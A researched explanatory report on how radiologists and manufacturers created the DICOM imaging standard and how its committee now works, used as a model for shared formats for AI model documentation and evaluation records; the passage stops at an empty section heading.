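# DICOM as a model for shared AI documentation and evaluation-record formats

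## What problem did DICOM solve, and what is the comparable problem in AI?

Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM) is the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. It lets a radiologist open a scan from one company's machine on another company's screen. In 1983, an association of radiologists and a trade association of equipment manufacturers began the work that led to the standard. Developers of the most capable AI models now have a related problem because each describes its models and reports its test results in its own way.

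Computed tomography (CT) scanners build cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. Around 1980, hardly anyone but a scanner's manufacturer could decode or even print its images, according to DICOM's *History*, the standard's official timeline. *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard* (Larobina, 2023) reports that up to the early 1990s, radiologists generally read scans from film, viewed the digital originals on the scanner's own console and rarely moved them anywhere else. Imaging departments could send images on tape or disk, but the recipient might not be able to read them.

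Maguire and Noz, in *Path to DICOM*, give a first-hand example from New York University in the 1970s. The head of radiology asked a colleague, James Schimpf, to work out which CT scanner the hospital should buy. Over several weeks, Schimpf scanned a phantom, an object built to mimic a human chest, on different manufacturers' machines around New York City. He learned what he needed about each machine's resolution and consistency, but the department could not use the data on the tapes he brought back because every manufacturer used its own format. His colleagues began decoding the formats, and a 1993 paper on the work by Maguire, Noz and two co-authors was subtitled "Twelve Years and Twenty-five Formats Later".

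The tapes were hard to read because an image file is a long run of numbers, which a reader can't interpret without knowing how they are laid out. For example, a color picture might be 128 points wide and 128 high, with three color values per point. One machine might write all three values for the first point, then all three for the second. Another might write the whole picture in one color at a time. Both files hold the same 49,152 numbers, but a program that reads them in the wrong order will display garbage. *A Standard Format for Digital Image Exchange* (Baxter, Hitchner and Maguire, 1982) proposed putting plain-text labels at the start of each tape, such as "Bytes per pixel := 2". Without labels, outsiders had to guess the layout. In the *Medical Image Format FAQ*, a guide to the manufacturers' formats, the compiler admits that much of the entry on one Siemens and Philips format is "guess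 work or hearsay from Usenet".

The 1982 proposal came from a task force of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which called the incompatibility a "serious impediment". The task force proposed a format only for exchange, which a machine would read or write when images came in or went out. This required less of manufacturers than changing how their machines stored images internally. The task force thought that change impractical because the companies had invested too much in hardware and software, much of the software was proprietary, and consensus looked out of reach. ISO's *Health informatics* (2017), the international edition of DICOM, likewise does not cover how a manufacturer implements any of the standard's features.

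With a shared exchange format, a hospital can buy its scanner from one company and its archive from another, and keep its old images readable when it replaces either. The maker of a viewing station perhaps gains the most, because it no longer has to decode each rival's files or ask permission to read them. Five scanner makers and four viewing-station makers would need twenty converters to cover every pairing, but only nine with a common format, one for each company. A scanner maker can sell to hospitals that already own another company's archive, but its existing customers can also switch to a competitor more easily. Not every manufacturer was quick to support digital archives. According to Applied Radiology, Fuji released a digital X-ray system in 1983, but it took almost a decade to persuade the company to send the images to a digital archive instead of printing them on film.

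The American College of Radiology (ACR), which represented the radiologists who used the equipment, and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), which represented its manufacturers, formed a joint committee that published the ACR-NEMA standard in 1985 and a second version in 1988. Those versions connected one device directly to another. The 1993 revision, which took the name DICOM, worked over ordinary computer networks. NEMA's imaging division still administers DICOM, according to *Reliable Images*, a case study by the American National Standards Institute. A DICOM file contains an image and a list of data elements, which are labeled items of information about the patient, the machine or the scan. Slice thickness, for example, has the same numeric label regardless of who built the scanner.

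### Declaring, testing and certifying

People use several terms about standards loosely, and the differences between those terms matter for understanding what DICOM did. Suppose a hospital owns a CT scanner from company A and is thinking of buying a viewing station from company B.

A *standard* is a document that gives rules for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body, according to the international standards bodies' definition used in Electropedia's *standard* (2013). DICOM is such a document. *Conformance* means that a product meets the document's requirements. Under DICOM, each manufacturer publishes a conformance statement, in which it reports which parts of the standard a product supports. Company A's statement lists the kinds of images its scanner can send, and company B's lists the kinds its station can receive. The hospital's engineer compares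 the two. According to the conformance part of DICOM (2026), the comparison should let a knowledgeable user determine whether, and how far, the two products might communicate.

*21st Century DICOM for Quantitative Imaging Research* (Clunie, 2017) quotes the engineering definition of interoperability as the ability of systems to exchange information and then use it. Clunie, the standard's editor, says conformance guarantees that the scanner will connect and the station will store the image, but not that the station will display the image correctly or be able to analyze it.

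To find that out, the hospital has to send some scans across and check the result. This is *validation*, a test of whether a product does what the standard requires or what its maker's statement promises. The template for conformance statements in DICOM (2024) makes this the user's responsibility. *Certification* is a formal finding by an authorized outside body that the product meets the standard. Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* separates it from a supplier's own declaration because the finding comes from an outside body. An *audit* examines records and practices as well as products. An auditor at company A might ask to see the tests behind its conformance statement and who signed them off. NIST, the US standards institute, groups audits with testing and inspection as ways of finding out whether something meets a requirement, and lists the supplier's declaration separately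 as a way of vouching for the result.

DICOM defines the form of a manufacturer's conformance statement but contains no conformance tests. According to the conformance part of DICOM (2026), the standard does not specify any procedure for testing a product against the standard or against the manufacturer's own statement. Larobina adds that compliance is voluntary and no certification mechanism exists. Other organizations built the testing that hospitals and manufacturers now use.

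### How AI developers report their tests

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers usually publish some *model documentation* with each release, describing the model's identity, training, intended uses, limits and test results. Each test result has, or should have, an *evaluation record*, a structured account of one test run covering the model, test, settings, scoring and results. Each run uses a *test harness*, the software and instructions for giving a model a test, including any tools the model may use.

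The harness can affect a model's score as much as the model itself does. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model that scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The weights and the exam were the same, and the difference came from the harness, but a reader who saw only the scores could easily have thought they belonged to two different models.

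Batzner and colleagues have been collecting published results into one format, and by May 2026 they had found 31 different formats in use. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built on that collection in *Evaluation Cards*, examining 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric. In 96.5% of them, at least one setting needed for a minimal rerun was missing, usually the cap on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. These figures may overstate how much developers leave unreported, because much of the collection comes from public leaderboards, and a setting mentioned in the middle of a developer's long PDF may never reach the collection. That would still be roughly the problem with Schimpf's tapes, because the information exists but the people who need it cannot get it out.

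People need different things from evaluation results. A company choosing a model wants to know which one will do its work best for the money. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, Reuel and colleagues found scores on the same mathematics test, MATH-500, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on which organization reported them. That difference is large enough to reverse a ranking, and the customer has no good way to tell how much of it is due to the model. Comparing accuracy alone can also miss differences in cost. Batzner and colleagues describe two agent programs, Codex and OpenClaw, that reached the same accuracy on one test with the same underlying model, but Codex cost less to run.

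Outside evaluators want to repeat a test to see whether they get the same answer. For tests in which a model uses tools over many steps, Reuel and colleagues found that every result in their collection lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the run. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and test. For these pairs, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

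An auditor, by contrast, has to establish whether a developer's claim is true, which takes a second source or access to the underlying logs. Only one party had reported the result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test in the collection. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, they disagreed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of that disagreement presumably comes from harmless variation in settings, but an auditor would need to see the settings to tell which part.

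Regulators have to compare reports from all the developers, often without much time or technical staff. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. All three reports contained several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The weak spots included example test questions and descriptions of how the testers had tried to draw out the model's full ability. A regulator needs those descriptions to judge whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out.

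### Readable, comparable and verifiable records

These complaints mix three aims that a common format might serve. The first is to make records *readable*, so that anyone's software can open a record and find the model, settings and score. The second is to make results *comparable*, so that two scores measure the same thing under similar conditions. The third is to make claims *verifiable*, so that an outsider can check whether the record is accurate.

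A record can have one of these properties without the others. Schimpf's scans were comparable because he had put the same phantom through every machine, but the tapes were unreadable. In AI, records can be readable while their results are not comparable. Perplexity, for example, is a common measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. To calculate it, a tester adds up the model's prediction error over a passage (L), divides it by the length of the passage (N), and takes the exponential, e^(L/N). Some programs count N in words and others in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Batzner and colleagues show that on the same passage, with the same total error, Llama-2-7B, another Meta model, has a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. Both figures are correct, and a readable file could label either one "perplexity". Someone comparing them by that label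 would conclude that they came from two models, one much better than the other.

Verification is harder still. DICOM defines slice thickness as the *nominal* thickness in millimeters, the value the scanner was set to produce. Any viewing station can read that value, but somebody has to scan a phantom and measure to check whether the real slice was that thick. AI records have the same problem. The collection that Reuel and colleagues use has a field for whether the developer or an independent party ran the test, but it relies on whoever submits the record to fill it in honestly.

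Readable records make the other two aims easier to pursue. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen published tests on three models, converted the official results and their own into one format, and compared them answer by answer. On one test, the two runs had used different questions, although both had followed the same recipe. On another, the official answers from one model were blank and had scored zero. The common format made both faults easy to find, though it corrected neither. They could not determine the cause of some smaller disagreements, because nobody had recorded how the model was being run.

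DICOM chiefly served the first aim. The introduction to DICOM (2026) lists the three goals of the 1983 committee: to communicate images regardless of the device's manufacturer, to help image archives grow and connect with other hospital systems, and to allow databases that many kinds of device could query. All three concern access to information. DICOM later made some progress on comparability, notably with a rule for displaying shades of gray so that an image looks alike on different monitors and on film. But Larobina reports that researchers who take measurements from magnetic resonance images still find that the details they need are optional, too coarse, or stored in fields that only the manufacturer can interpret. Conforming to DICOM also doesn't verify a file's contents, since a file can give the wrong slice thickness and still be valid.

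## How did radiologists and competing manufacturers come to agree on DICOM?

The two associations took about ten years to achieve even the modest aim of making images readable. Manufacturers discussed how to connect their equipment at a conference in January 1982, but few products used either the 1985 or the 1988 version of the ACR-NEMA standard. In October 1993 manufacturers approved a third version, DICOM, which spread quickly. The same committee wrote all three versions, so the difference in adoption must be due mostly to DICOM's design and to changes since the earlier versions in computer networks and the market for them.

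### How the committee began

The 1982 conference was the first on picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store a hospital's scans and send them to viewing stations. One session was for equipment manufacturers. *Equipment Manufacturers' View On PACS* (Wake, Arink and colleagues, 1982) lists 22 participants, whom the conference chairman asked for short statements and then "some lively discussion". One participant was Steven Horii, a physician who later co-chaired the ACR-NEMA committee. In 1978 he had written a paper with Schimpf and with Maguire and Noz, the New York group that could not read its own CT tapes.

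People were already writing about standards and formats. PACS History's bibliography of the field, *Links to Additional Information*, lists six papers on them from that month. One presented the physicists' tape format, and another described the tapes used for Landsat satellite images. A third, by R. Schneider of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, discussed the role of standards in image archives.

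The FDA appears again a year later, in Clunie's listing of a 1983 "ad hoc meeting between FDA, ACR & NEMA" just before the committee's first meeting. Clunie does not say what the agency wanted. There is little evidence that the FDA pushed the two associations together, or that manufacturers wrote a standard to stop the regulator from writing one. PACS History's *List of Documents* includes a 1992 submission to the FDA for a small hospital image archive, so the agency was reviewing such products one at a time. The earliest FDA guidance on them in that list is a draft from August 1993, and the final rule classifying them dates from 1998, well after manufacturers had approved DICOM.

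Sources disagree about when the committee began. DICOM's introduction gives 1983, *Update Of The ACR-NEMA Standard Committee* (Wang, Best and colleagues, 1988) gives January 1984, and a few accounts give 1982. These dates probably refer to different steps. PACS History lists minutes dated November 12, 1983, from the first meeting of a NEMA technical committee with the ACR's subcommittee on computer standards. The two associations may then have formalized the arrangement in January 1984, and 1982 may be the year of the conference.

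Radiologists started the effort. In Health Imaging's *DICOM Turns 20*, Herman Oosterwijk, a consultant who works on the standard, recalls that ACR members wanted to send their images to workstations for 3D processing or planning radiation therapy. This worked only if the workstation and the scanner came from the same company. The ACR could say what its members needed, but only manufacturers could build it, and none of them could commit the others. The competing manufacturers already belonged to NEMA. The resulting committee included radiologists and industry experts, so the interface's future users and builders worked on the same text.

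### The versions of 1985 and 1988

The committee worked fast at first. Wang and colleagues report that it produced a standard in two years with three working groups. Its members followed the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, which divides communication between computers into seven layers, from the physical connection, such as plugs and voltages, up to the operations a program requests, such as storing an image. In principle, engineers can replace one layer without rewriting the others.

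The 1985 standard specified a 50-pin connector that moved 16 bits at a time over a dedicated cable between two machines. A hospital could run that cable from a CT scanner to a viewing station, but to send the scanner's images to an archive as well, it needed another connection or a network. Using a network required a separate device called a network interface unit. The standard did not cover the network itself, and according to Health Imaging, the committee let manufacturers choose which one to use. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and still sell incompatible networks to the same hospital.

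The committee stopped there because in the early 1980s nobody knew which kind of network would become standard. TCP/IP, the set of rules the internet now uses, was one of several candidates. The US government was promoting a rival set based on OSI, and General Motors and other large manufacturers wanted broadband instead of Ethernet. Philips built its first PACS on broadband, and Michigan State University sent images from three CT scanners over a commercial cable television system. The official Ethernet standard came out only in 1985, the same year as the first ACR-NEMA version. If the committee had chosen a network and guessed wrong, it could have tied hospitals to equipment that the rest of the computer industry had abandoned.

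The text was also vague and contradicted itself in places, according to *DICOM Standard* (2011), a blog post on the format's history. The post is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the committee's revisions of October 1986 and January 1988. Version 2.0, published in 1988, combined these revisions with new material, including commands for display devices, more data elements and a new scheme for identifying images. It kept the point-to-point cable, which now had 25 pairs of wires.

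The ACR-NEMA standard also set only a minimum level of conformance, so buyers could not tell from a product's conformance which optional features it had. The standard had no file format either, so it could not be used to exchange images on disks.

According to DICOM's timeline, version 2.0 gained increasing acceptance among manufacturers, but the people who wrote the standard reported slow progress at the time. Horii, Hill and colleagues (1990), in *ACR-NEMA standards activity*, observed that products were only then getting past the prototype stage, five years after the 1985 standard was published. Two years later, Bennett, Snavely and colleagues (1992), in *Review of the American College of Radiology--National Electrical Manufacturers' Association standards activity*, still described implementations of that standard as "just now becoming available". Committee members had an incentive to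 report success, so their less favorable account deserves more weight than the timeline's.

In May 1990 six companies gave the first demonstration of version 2.0, spending three days at Georgetown University connecting equipment through it. They included General Electric's medical division and two smaller firms, DeJarnette Research Systems and Merge Technologies, whose business was connecting other companies' machines. Getting from a published standard to a demonstration of this kind had taken five years, and manufacturers were already planning to connect their scanners through networks instead. Oosterwijk concluded that the decade taught the participants more about how not to connect equipment than about how to do it.

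### Rival and interim formats

While the ACR-NEMA standard went largely unused, other groups worked on their own formats. Maguire and Noz (1988) counted three groups formed since the physicists published their tape format: the ACR-NEMA committee, a Scandinavian collaboration on planning radiation therapy, and a European nuclear medicine project, COST B2. In January 1989 the European project adopted a standard based on the physicists' format, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand also adopted it. But the Scandinavian and European projects each served one branch of medicine, so a hospital with several kinds of scanner would have needed several formats.

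Siemens and Philips instead wrote a format between themselves. PACS History lists their *Standard Product Interconnect* (SPI), a 234-page document dated December 1, 1987, a few weeks before the last revision of ACR-NEMA version 1.0. SPI is presumably the Siemens and Philips format that the *Medical Image Format FAQ* describes partly from hearsay. Two companies can agree faster than twenty, and their customers would benefit from being able to mix both companies' machines. But owners of other companies' scanners would have gained nothing unless those companies had been willing to follow a format written by two competitors. Even the partners needed more detail, and in March 1988 Siemens issued a 46-page addendum on how its own equipment implemented the SPI image format.

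Ultrasound manufacturers wanted to move images from scanners to other devices on disks, which the ACR-NEMA standard didn't support. Many of them adopted the data exchange file format (DEFF) as a standard to use until DICOM was ready. In response, the committee added parts 10 to 12, which dealt with file formats, to the draft of DICOM in late 1992. Diagnostic Imaging's *DICOM approval sets stage for vendor connectivity* (1993) attributes the addition partly to DEFF. By 1994 the committee was preparing a definition for ultrasound images on removable media, and it completed the supplements for disks in 1995. Ultrasound companies then had less reason to maintain their own format.

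### What manufacturers stood to gain and lose

A scanner maker had an incentive to keep its format private, because customers would then need its workstations to read their scans. JIRA, the trade association of Japan's imaging equipment makers, recounts that some companies built workstations that could show several kinds of images side by side, but only images from their own machines. Most hospitals owned equipment from several manufacturers, so no such workstation could show all their images, and complaints grew.

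This strategy depended on hospitals buying the rest of the system, but most did not, so manufacturers were protecting their shares of a market that barely existed. According to Diagnostic Imaging's 1994 report *OEM shift to DICOM begins with feelers between competitors*, the PACS market "fizzled for years". Few hospitals would risk money on a proprietary network that might quickly become obsolete. A hospital that bought one would have depended on a single company for its future scanners, and on that company staying in the business. Waiting was less risky, because radiologists could keep reading film.

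Some manufacturers gave up on selling whole systems, and a company with no network of its own to sell loses little by opening up its scanners. Philips tried selling whole systems with partners including AT&T and Raytel, then pulled back and developed workstations with DICOM connections. In 1995 Diagnostic Imaging reported that only Siemens and General Electric, of the five big scanner makers, still offered PACS in the traditional sense. Part of this retreat came after the 1993 vote, so it may have been a result of DICOM as well as a cause. But Philips and AT&T were already planning to restructure their joint venture in January 1991.

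Picker International, another large scanner maker, reached that position before the standard was ready. In December 1991, it signed agreements with four PACS companies to improve their access to its scanner data, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Vendors move closer to open PACS networking* (1991). Its vice president said that Picker did not intend to become a PACS supplier and wanted "a port" for whatever workstations and archives came along. One agreement involved custom interfaces that did not follow ACR-NEMA, so Picker evidently cared more about connecting its scanners to other companies' equipment than about how the connection was made.

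Fuji moved more cautiously. It hired Analogic to design an interface board for its digital X-ray equipment, and it would make the board available to companies building PACS. A Fuji director said the company would cooperate "in most cases". That left Fuji free to turn down a particular company, which is harder for a manufacturer once its products support a public standard.

Companies that sold products for connecting equipment had the clearest interest in a standard. Merge offered manufacturers a software toolkit for adding DICOM to their products without writing the basic code themselves. Dwight Simon, a vice president, and two other Merge employees helped develop the first nine parts of DICOM. The company also sold converter boxes for scanners with proprietary interfaces. Simon predicted that demand for the boxes would grow, at least for a while, even though a common standard might seem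 to threaten that business. He said hospitals had not believed that their equipment could be connected, and now that they did, they also wanted to connect old machines that would never support DICOM.

In the early 1990s, the European standards body, CEN, was writing standards for health care computing that would bind any manufacturer selling equipment in the European Community. American standards were voluntary, and several organizations wrote them. Robert Hindel, a former Philips manager, chaired MedPACS, the NEMA section for PACS companies. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Panel will integrate PACS into international standards*, he explained that the Europeans would deal with American groups only if those groups united under a member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

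The American groups, including the ACR and NEMA, met representatives of CEN and the FDA that March and agreed to coordinate their work through a panel at ANSI, the US member of ISO. They disagreed about whether health care needed one standard or several compatible ones, and settled on "nonredundant and nonconflicting standards". Scanner makers risked having to build one interface for American hospitals and another for European ones.

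According to ACR-NEMA's 1995 brochure *The DICOM V3.0 Standard*, the European standards body CEN adopted DICOM for its own standard, MEDICOM, and JIRA based a new version of the Japanese industry's standard on it. William Mortimore, Merge's president, said in 1994 that Japanese manufacturers were paying attention to DICOM because of their sales in Europe and North America, and that the Japanese market had little to do with their interest.

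### The third version and the 1993 vote

By the early 1990s the committee could specify networking itself instead of leaving it to others. DICOM could send its messages over TCP/IP, which ran on ordinary Ethernet equipment, so a scanner needed only one network connection regardless of how many machines it sent images to. As a hedge, the version that manufacturers approved also allowed connections through OSI and the old 50-pin plug. TCP/IP became the main one over the following years.

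The committee also defined services, such as storing or printing an image, and set out how a machine must react to a command. The earlier versions covered the transfer of data and mostly left its purpose implicit. DICOM gives each image a unique identifier and also identifies the series and examination it belongs to, so an archive can file an incoming slice in the right place and update its count of the images in that examination. If a physician reprocesses an image in a way that could affect the diagnosis, the new version gets its own identifier so that nobody confuses it with the original.

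The committee also began to require a conformance statement for each product, which Oosterwijk calls revolutionary for a healthcare standard. Companies had already shown DICOM in public at the 1992 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In September 1993, six implementations, all built on the same test software, exchanged data in a trial.

A month later, the 21 companies in NEMA's MedPACS section voted on the standard. According to Horii, eighteen approved it, one abstained and two did not vote. The ACR's board of chancellors also approved it. The 1995 brochure dates the approval to November, possibly because the committee was counting a later formal step. The vote covered the first nine parts of DICOM. The three parts that the committee had added partly because of DEFF were still unfinished.

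A yes vote committed a company to little, since it could still choose which parts of the standard to support or ignore it altogether. The companies' decision to assign their own engineers to work on DICOM is better evidence of commitment, and Horii named it as part of the reason for the standard's success.

Few people close to the work thought the problem was solved. Wayne DeJarnette, whose company had been at Georgetown, said that DICOM products a hospital bought from two companies at the time were unlikely to work together smoothly. He also worried about overselling, because companies that "couldn't spell DICOM a little while ago" were now promoting it hard.

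Mortimore expected manufacturers to need another couple of years to work out how to interpret the text, which had less explanatory material than the earlier versions. He said well-intentioned people could interpret some passages differently. The 1985 text had been vague too, but in 1994 the big scanner makers were testing their products against one another's, so they could settle unclear points by experience. Mortimore thought the vagueness might even help, because it left room to adapt the standard to what hospitals turned out to need. He was not a neutral judge, since his company sold the toolkit for making such adaptations.

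### Other specialties join

Once manufacturers had approved DICOM, other branches of medicine wanted their own images in it. In 1994 Simon described a rush of outside groups, from ultrasound, endoscopy, cardiology and radiation therapy, trying to get definitions for their data accepted. The American College of Cardiology helped to develop a definition for angiography, the X-ray imaging of blood vessels. At the college's annual meeting in March 1995, companies demonstrated a prototype that exchanged angiography studies on recordable CDs. Each specialty could reuse the existing rules for networks, patient details and conformance, and had to define only what was specific to its own images.

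This left a committee of radiologists and manufacturers deciding on formats for cardiologists. In 1995 it reorganized as the DICOM Standards Committee, which allowed formal representation for every medical specialty that uses imaging, and the American College of Cardiology joined. According to the 1995 brochure, the committee had already named the standard "DICOM" instead of calling it a third version of "ACR-NEMA", partly because other organizations had contributed and partly because the standard could now serve fields outside radiology.

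### Which conditions mattered most

The joint committee was necessary but not enough. Radiologists and competing manufacturers were working together by early 1984, but for years afterward their standard had little effect on what hospitals could buy. An AI committee of developers and evaluators could likewise publish a format within two years that hardly anyone uses.

Pressure from buyers probably did the most to move manufacturers away from closed formats. Hospitals independently declined to buy networks that might leave them with incompatible equipment, which made a closed format less valuable to the company that owned it. In its 1995 brochure, the committee likewise wrote that competing suppliers were cooperating better because users now expected their equipment to work together. The brochure is promotional, but the trade press and the retreat of Philips and Picker from selling whole systems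 support the same explanation.

The committee's design choices helped because, like the physicists' tape format, they didn't require companies to change the inside of their machines. The layered design also let the committee replace the lower layers when the cable proved a dead end, while keeping the basic scheme of labeled data elements, which Clunie traces back to the ACR-NEMA versions. The failed standards were therefore useful as drafts, because without them the committee would have had to settle the network and the description of a medical image at the same time.

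The network was mostly a matter of luck, because the computer industry made TCP/IP and Ethernet common for reasons unrelated to radiology. The committee deserves credit for still being at work when that happened and for being willing to replace a standard its members had spent years on. But it could not have sped up the change, and if networks had stayed divided for another ten years, DICOM might have been used as little as version 2.0. It is hard to say exactly how much each cause contributed, because the spread of networks, the poor market for PACS and the pressure from Europe overlapped in the few years before the vote.

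Two other outcomes could easily have been different. If Siemens and Philips had persuaded General Electric to adopt SPI, three of the largest manufacturers might have set the format without the radiologists. CEN could also have made a separate European standard binding on everyone who sold in Europe. It chose DICOM instead, which spared manufacturers a second interface and gave companies far from the American committee a commercial reason to follow its work.

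## How does the DICOM committee decide what goes into the standard?

The DICOM Standards Committee has kept changing the standard since the 1993 vote, and many more organizations now take part. In April 2020 it set out its procedures for membership, voting, meetings and patents in a 24-page document (DICOM Standards Committee, 2020). It has since shortened two of the deadlines.

### Who has a vote

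Members are organizations with a "direct and material interest" in the committee's work. Each belongs to one of three interest categories: producers, users or general interest. Companies and trade associations such as JIRA are producers. Professional bodies are users, as are hospitals and radiology practices under the procedures. Government agencies and universities can be users or general interest, and other standards bodies can be producers or general interest.

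A company has one voting representative, while a professional body can appoint up to three. The extra seats presumably give users some weight against the many companies that make imaging equipment. A company can gain a second seat if one of its divisions has separate interests and makes its own decisions. Two Canon companies, for example, had seats in December 2022. Earlier procedures (DICOM Standards Committee, 1998) let each professional body appoint any number of representatives up to 20% of the membership.

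When an organization applies to join, the committee considers whether any one category of member might dominate, then decides by majority vote. It does not check for dominance in individual ballots. A change to the standard needs no separate majority among users, so producers could pass one over users' objections if they cast enough of the votes.

Two co-chairs lead the committee, one from a producer and one from a user. They serve two-year terms that end in alternate years. In December 2022 the co-chairs were Brad Genereaux of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Lawrence Tarbox of the University of Arkansas.

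The secretariat is the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), NEMA's imaging division. It organizes the meetings, sends out ballots, publishes the standard and provides lawyers. MITA also holds the copyright, and appeals against the committee's decisions follow MITA's procedures. So the manufacturers' trade association runs the daily business of a committee in which manufacturers vote. The committee has some protection because it can appoint a different secretariat, and MITA would then have to hand over the copyright and trademarks.

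Dues supplement the money MITA puts in. According to the DICOM Standards Committee's *DICOM Standard Committee Membership*, a vendor pays $1,800 a year if it belongs to MITA or NEMA and $9,850 if it does not. Medical societies pay $2,500, or nothing if they provide the secretariat for one of the working groups. Trade associations, standards bodies, government agencies and observers pay nothing. Observers can attend meetings and comment but not vote.

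### From proposal to final text

The DICOM Standards Committee lists 34 working groups, which write the changes to the standard. Each is responsible for a type of image, a branch of medicine or a technical subject such as security. One group, WG-06, maintains the base standard and keeps the whole text consistent. It must approve every *supplement*, the committee's term for a large addition, before public comment, again before the vote and again before publication.

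Supplement 236, a typical example, covers how software displays waveforms, such as recordings of electrical activity in the heart or brain. Like every supplement, it began as a work item, a short proposal to the full committee. A work item must describe a need that the existing standard cannot meet, estimate the work involved and give some indication that both users and producers might adopt the result. According to the DICOM Standards Committee's *Submit Work Item Proposal*, the working group must submit it at least two weeks before a committee meeting. The author should attend the meeting to present it, and new editors get a mentor.

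A majority of the members present can approve a work item. They probably approved this one in April 2022, since *2022年度 DICOM委員会 成果報告* (中野, 2023), a report for JIRA, lists a proposal called "Waveform Display" among those accepted that month. That December, the committee sent back the web services group's proposal for a new structure for the descriptive data that accompanies images. *Minutes DICOM Standard Committee (DSC)* (DICOM Standards Committee, 2022) shows that members wanted the group to explain why Supplement 157 would not suffice. Members had started that supplement about ten years earlier so that the same group would not have to invent a new approach.

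Once the committee has approved a work item, the working group writes a draft. Silvia Winkler of DICOM Usergroup Austria presented the waveform draft to WG-06 in September 2022 on behalf of the neurophysiology group, and WG-06 gave it the number 236. The working group then revises its draft, often over several WG-06 meetings, until WG-06 considers it ready for outsiders to read.

The 2020 procedures allow 45 days for public comment. The draft goes to the committee's full mailing list, and the working group must also try to find interested parties elsewhere in the world. The working group has to address every comment it receives. If addressing them leads to substantial technical changes, WG-06 can order another round of public comment.

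Some supplements then go through an optional trial, in which the working group publishes a stable draft for a fixed number of months so that companies can build prototypes before anyone votes on the text. The DICOM Standards Committee's *Minutes* (2020) include a work item on 3D web services whose three-year timeline allowed for such a trial.

The secretariat then sends members a letter ballot, now generally by electronic means. Under the 2020 procedures, members have 49 days to vote, so that representatives can consult their organizations. A member who votes no must explain why and, if possible, suggest wording that would remove the objection. A supplement passes if at least two-thirds of the yes and no votes are yes and members return more than half of the ballots.

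Suppose the secretariat sends out 60 ballots and 40 come back. The vote is valid because more than half were returned. If six of the 40 abstain, the supplement needs two-thirds of the remaining 34 votes, which rounds up to 23, so 12 no votes would defeat it. Abstentions count toward turnout but not for or against the change. At the minimum turnout of 31 ballots, with no abstentions, 21 yes votes would be enough, or about a third of the membership.

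Turnout can be even lower, because members who ignore two ballots in a row no longer count toward the total, although they can still vote. According to the June minutes of DICOM WG-06 (2022), twelve members voted yes, none voted no and three abstained on Supplement 209, which rewrote the rules for manufacturers' conformance statements. The committee had 57 voting representatives that December. For 15 ballots to be more than half the total, at most 29 members can have counted toward it.

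None of the four ballots in those minutes received a no vote. Members seem to settle most disagreements earlier, in the working groups and WG-06, so an organization that first objects at the ballot is probably too late. Its objection can still have some effect, since the working group must consider every comment submitted with a ballot and record how it responded. WG-06 can also order a new vote if the text changes substantially.

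After WG-06 gives its last approval, the secretariat publishes the final text, which immediately becomes part of the standard. Supplement 236 reached this point in January 2025, according to the minutes of DICOM WG-06 (2025), about 33 months after its probable start.

The committee shortened the minimum periods for public comment and letter ballots to 35 days in September 2022. WG-06 had asked for the change because it meets only five times a year and authors needed more time to address comments before the next meeting. Some members worried that they could not translate a document and collect reactions in five weeks. As a compromise, WG-06 usually sets five weeks for short, simple supplements and seven for the rest, according to its September minutes (DICOM WG-06, 2022). For the first ballot under the new system, the secretariat planned to ask CIMICS, a Chinese imaging standards institute,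 whether it needed longer.

### Corrections and new editions

Most changes are much smaller than Supplement 236. Someone notices a contradictory table or a missing code and submits a change proposal, which needs no work item. WG-06 decides whether to accept it, works on the wording and puts it in a packet with other finished proposals. The full committee then votes on the packet by letter ballot, under the same two-thirds rule.

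On November 18, 2024, the secretariat sent out one such packet, CPack-129, with 19 proposals. One formally defined "Attribute Value", a basic term in the standard. Another added a flag to indicate that the tiles in a microscope image do not overlap, and a third added a missing abbreviation. When voting closed 35 days later, 17 members had approved the packet and none had opposed it or abstained. WG-06 discussed the comments in mid-January, amended some of the text and approved all 19 proposals. At the same meeting it accepted 31 new proposals and rejected three.

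Members can object to one proposal without holding up the others. JIRA's *2025年度 医用画像システム部会 合同報告会* (2025) reports that the association supported 99 of the 100 proposals in CPack-129 and the four packets around it, and opposed one. WG-06 can also hold back a proposal that nobody voted against. In September 2022 it approved 14 of the 15 proposals in a packet and held back the other so that Canon and the radiotherapy group could work on it together.

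The secretariat incorporates the approved changes into a new edition several times a year. *DICOM 2025c Release* (Knazik, 2025) announced the third edition of 2025 on July 24, and *DICOM 2026b Release* (Knazik, 2026) announced the second edition of 2026 on April 7. Errors therefore need not stay in the standard for years, as they did in the 1985 version.

Frequent new editions can cause trouble for a regulator that needs to cite a fixed text. In 2022 WG-06 learned that the FDA would stop accepting the 2016 edition in applications to sell new devices and would accept edition 2021e instead. The group wanted the FDA to write "2021e or later". It also objected to the exclusion of older editions, because the committee avoids changes that would stop existing products from working. One suggestion was that manufacturers should have to update only their documents, not their software.

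The committee also tries to prevent competing versions of the text. Only the English edition is authoritative, and publishing a translation requires permission. A national body can narrow the options DICOM allows, for example by requiring particular character sets, but only in a separate document that does not contradict the standard.

### What members may not discuss

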